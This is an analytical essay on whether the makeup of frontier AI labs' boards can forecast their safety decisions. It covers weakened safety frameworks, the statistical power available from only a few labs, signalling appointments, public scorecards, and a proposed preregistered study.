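The motive behind OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is hard to confirm, which makes the decision less useful as an outcome to study than it first appears. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) and *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News) both relied on the company's own explanation.

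Counting such delays would also reward the wrong labs. A lab that tests its models badly will find fewer reasons to hold one back, and a lab that never announces release dates can delay a model without anyone noticing. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about interventions in general. Frequent stops may mean that supervisors are vigilant or that earlier controls are weak.

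Changes to published safety policies are easier to measure, since outsiders can compare the old text with the new one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria and found scores from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. A researcher could apply the same criteria to every new version and record when the score falls. But companies often don't explain their revisions, so outsiders can't easily tell a weaker commitment from a sensible update. Many policies also use phrases like "as appropriate," which let a company change what it does without changing the text.

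Policies may also change in the same direction at every lab. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. If all four did this, differences between their boards can't explain it. Those differences might explain who moved first or how far each company went, so a researcher should also record when each policy changed and by how much.

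A workable outcome to predict might be whether a lab publishes a safety policy within 12 months that removes or loosens a condition for training or releasing a model, without adding an equally strict one. People will still disagree about some cases, but they can all compare the old and new policies.

Showing that a board made the decision is harder. Stelling and colleagues found meaningful board oversight of risk in only three of the 12 policies (those of OpenAI, the Korean company Naver and, to a lesser extent, Anthropic). Chief executives usually kept a lot of discretion over whether to go ahead. The Future of Life Institute could not tell who at Google DeepMind, apart from its executives, can stop a release.

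For some labs, it isn't obvious which board to study. Google DeepMind is part of Google, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. The parent companies' directors also oversee search advertising or rockets, and were presumably chosen partly for that.

Policy changes are somewhat easier to trace than releases, because at Anthropic the board has to approve them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that labs record who supplied the evidence for every consequential decision, who objected beforehand and who decided, and that the public see a summary. Researchers could then set aside the decisions that never reached a board, which may be most of them.

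### How many labs it would take

Suppose that board composition really does predict policy changes, with a correlation of 0.3. That would explain 9 percent of the variation, a respectable result by the standards of research on boards. This formula gives the approximate number of independent cases needed to detect it:

*n = ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ arctanh(r))² + 3*

Here *r* is the true correlation and *n* is the number of cases. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation that exists. The arctanh function stretches the scale of correlations so that the margin of error depends only on the number of cases.

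Detecting a correlation of 0.3 requires 85 cases, and there are far fewer frontier AI labs than that. The arctanh of 0.3 is 0.3095. Dividing 2.80 by this gives 9.05, the square of that is about 82, and adding 3 gives 85. The table uses the same formula to go from the number of cases to the correlation they can detect.

| Independent cases | Smallest correlation with an 80% chance of detection |
| --- | --- |
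| 6 leading labs | 0.92 |
| 9 companies, as in the AI Safety Index | 0.82 |
| 12 companies with safety policies, as in Stelling and colleagues' study | 0.73 |
| 85 | 0.30 |

With six labs, then, board composition would have to explain about 85 percent of the variation in their conduct. Being an employee representative strongly predicted Swedish directors' survey answers, but it explained only 29 percent of the variation in them.

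If the true correlation between board composition and a lab's choices were 0.3, a study of six labs would have roughly an 8 percent chance of detecting it. With six cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so any study that did detect the link would report it as nearly three times as strong as it really is.

Using several years of data from each lab helps less than it seems to. Suppose six labs supply five years each, which makes 30 observations. Their boards stay the same, and the outcomes in any two years at the same lab have a correlation of 0.8. The number of independent cases that these data are worth is:

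*labs × years ÷ (1 + (years − 1) × 0.8) = 30 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 7*

Even a century of such data would provide less information than eight independent cases, because each year mostly repeats the earlier ones. Years in which a board changes are more useful because researchers can compare the lab before and after the change, but a lab may have only a few such years.

The labs aren't fully independent of each other either. Some have made their pledges to pause conditional on what competitors do, so one lab's decision can lead directly to another's. Six labs that copy each other may provide only as much evidence as three or four independent ones.

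### Which comes first

Changes in a board give early warning only if they come before the events they are meant to predict. After sorting directors into groups, Hillman and colleagues followed American airlines through deregulation, which exposed the companies to much more competition. The airlines changed their boards in response, so anyone watching for new directors would have learned about the upheaval later than they could have from the newspapers.

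With enough data, researchers could test both directions using two regressions:

*conduct this year = a + b × board last year + c × conduct last year + error*

*board this year = d + e × conduct last year + f × board last year + error*

If *b* is clearly different from zero, last year's board composition helps to forecast a lab's conduct, even after accounting for the lab's past conduct. If *e* is clearly different from zero, the lab's conduct helps to forecast who joins the board. Both can be true. A clear *b* would be useful to a forecaster even if it reflected how directors were selected rather than their influence on the lab.

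Six labs provide too little data for these regressions, so a list of dates may be more useful. For each policy change, it would show when the lab published the new text, when drafting began (if known outside the lab), and when directors joined or left in the two years before. It would include departures because they mattered at OpenAI in 2023.

An indicator can also precede an event and still be useless for predicting it. If OpenAI lists its shares in 2027, the appointments of its two bankers will have preceded the listing but added little new information, because the press already expected it.

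### Appointments meant to reassure

Labs know that investors and critics read their announcements, so a lab that wants to raise money may appoint a banker to show that it takes its finances seriously, and one that has just had a safety scandal may appoint a safety researcher. Outsiders can learn from such an appointment whom the lab wants to reassure, but not necessarily what it will do.

When a lab appoints a safety researcher to its board, the appointment is better evidence that the lab is careful if it comes in quiet times than if it follows a scandal. Suppose half of all labs are careful and half are careless, and that in quiet times 60 percent of the careful ones and 20 percent of the careless ones make such an appointment. An outsider who sees one can then be 75 percent confident that the lab is careful. If pressure after a scandal raises those figures to 70 and 50 percent, the same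 appointment justifies only 58 percent confidence.

An appointment made to reassure people can suggest the opposite of what a lab will do. A lab that planned to drop a safety pledge and expected criticism might first recruit a respected safety researcher to its board. If several labs did this, safety appointments would come before weaker policies, even though the researchers had opposed the changes or never had a vote on them.

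Adams and colleagues looked for something similar in companies' descriptions of their directors. They checked whether companies with poor results wrote more about each director, which might suggest they were trying to make their boards look better. Companies with below-median profitability used slightly fewer words per director, about 65 compared with 68 for the others. This is only mildly reassuring, since a flattering description can be short.

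An appointment is a more credible signal when it constrains the lab. Giving a safety researcher a vote on a committee that can block a release constrains the lab more than giving them an observer's seat, because the lab may later have to hold back a release it wants. Researchers should therefore record each director's powers as well as their professional background.

### Other things to watch

Board composition also has to compete with other indicators that outsiders can follow.

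| Indicator | What outsiders can check | Main weakness as a warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Board composition | Names and careers, from the day of appointment | Depends on how coders classify a few people |
| Appointing power | Charters and prospectuses | Rarely changes, so it says little about timing |
| Equity stakes | Filings by listed companies | Often secret at private labs |
| Committee vetoes | Published policies | May never have been used |
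| Access to information | Rules on what managers must tell the board | The reports themselves are usually secret |
| Need for capital | Funding rounds, losses and computing contracts | Pushes nearly every lab in the same direction |

The power to appoint directors probably best predicts which labs could resist commercial pressure for long, and the need for capital best predicts when that pressure will be strongest. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Outsiders could watch that pressure build with each contract, while the board's makeup changed only occasionally.

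A board's veto power may not show how the board will act, though it looks like the most direct indicator. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact." Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 percent for board-level oversight because its policy lets the board reverse management's decisions, but they were scoring the policy's wording, and they warn that companies may not do what their documents promise.

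Some of these indicators may only work together. A director's career, for example, might help predict a lab's choices only if the director also has information and a vote. When Stelling and colleagues reviewed xAI's policy, it described no regular reports to the board, unlike Anthropic's. A safety researcher on a board that receives no reports would know of little to object to.

Six labs are too few to show which combination of indicators matters. A regression with five indicators and an intercept would fit six labs perfectly even if the indicators were random numbers. A researcher therefore has to choose one or two indicators in advance. Based on evidence from other hybrid organizations, I expect board composition to be a weaker predictor than the power to appoint directors and the need for capital.

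### What the scorecards leave out

None of the main public scorecards appears to grade labs on their directors' careers. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies based on 37 indicators and the judgment of seven outside experts. Three of its four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. The fourth, "Company Structure & Mandate," is the closest to directors' careers, but it covers legal form, ownership and directors' duties. Its evidence describes how Anthropic's trust gains the power to choose directors and what OpenAI's safety committee oversees, but doesn't assess the members of either body. The institute described Anthropic's structure as unchanged since summer 2025, although the trust had added a member in January 2026.

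A test of whether board composition predicts these grades would be hard to interpret. A lab's legal structure is part of its grade, so a link between governance and the grade would be partly built in. The grades also depend on how much a company discloses. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and all four received low grades. The institute also acknowledges that its reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments.

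Other scorecards measure different things. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a board has a role in managing risk, but not who its members are. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A model could score well even if its developer had recently dropped a safety pledge.

Scorecards can reasonably leave board composition out of their grades for now. If labs earned points for appointing safety researchers, some would appoint them for the points, and the appointments would become worse evidence of a lab's future choices. The scorecards could still list each director's career, votes and appointing body without grading them. After a few years, that list would be more useful to researchers than another grade.

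### A test with its predictions written down

Researchers who already know what the labs did can nearly always find a pattern. If they try three ways of coding directors, two outcomes and four time lags, they run 24 tests. If those tests were independent and composition had no effect, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5 percent level would be 71 percent. Medical researchers register their main test before a trial begins to avoid this problem, and a study of AI labs could do the same.

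The study could run from 2027 to 2029 and cover the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues examined. Each January, two coders would record every director's longest career, who appointed them, and which decisions they can vote on. Where a separate body such as Anthropic's trust oversees the board, they would do the same for its members. The main measure would look at whichever body approves the safety policy and calculate the share of its votes held by people who had spent most of their careers on AI safety. Other coders, who didn't know who sat on the boards, would read the old and new policies with the companies' names removed and decide whether each lab had loosened a condition that year.

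The researchers would also publish two forecasts for each lab every January. The first would use the lab's past conduct, its need for capital, who appoints its directors and what its competitors had recently done. The second would add board composition. Twelve companies are too few to estimate how much each factor matters, so the researchers would have to set each factor's weight in advance, perhaps using data from other hybrid organizations.

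Researchers could compare forecasts made with and without board composition using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose 30 percent of labs loosen their policies in a typical year. A forecaster who always says 30 percent will score about 0.21. If board composition correctly separates the half of labs with a 40 percent risk from the half with a 20 percent risk, a forecaster who uses it will score 0.20, so a real but modest signal would improve accuracy only slightly.

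Each explanation of how boards work predicts something different:

| If this is true | The researchers should find this |
| --- | --- |
| Directors' careers change decisions | Policies loosen less often after safety researchers gain votes, but not after they become observers |
| Labs choose directors who fit their plans | Conduct starts to change before the directors arrive |
| Labs appoint safety researchers to reassure critics | The appointments follow scandals, and conduct afterward is no stricter |
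| Appointing power matters more than careers | The second forecast is no better than the first |

More than one row could turn out to be right, since selection and influence can work together.

Twelve companies over three years would provide 36 observations. Even if these were independent, the correlation would have to be at least 0.45 for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, so the study could miss a modest link. Adding about 75 benefit corporations and nonprofit hospitals, each counted once, would bring the total above 85 organizations. The added organizations would need a comparable outcome, such as cutting a promised service, and a pattern among hospitals might not hold for AI labs. The researchers should therefore also report the labs' results separately, and state before the first forecast how much better the second set of forecasts must be for them to recommend watching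 boards.
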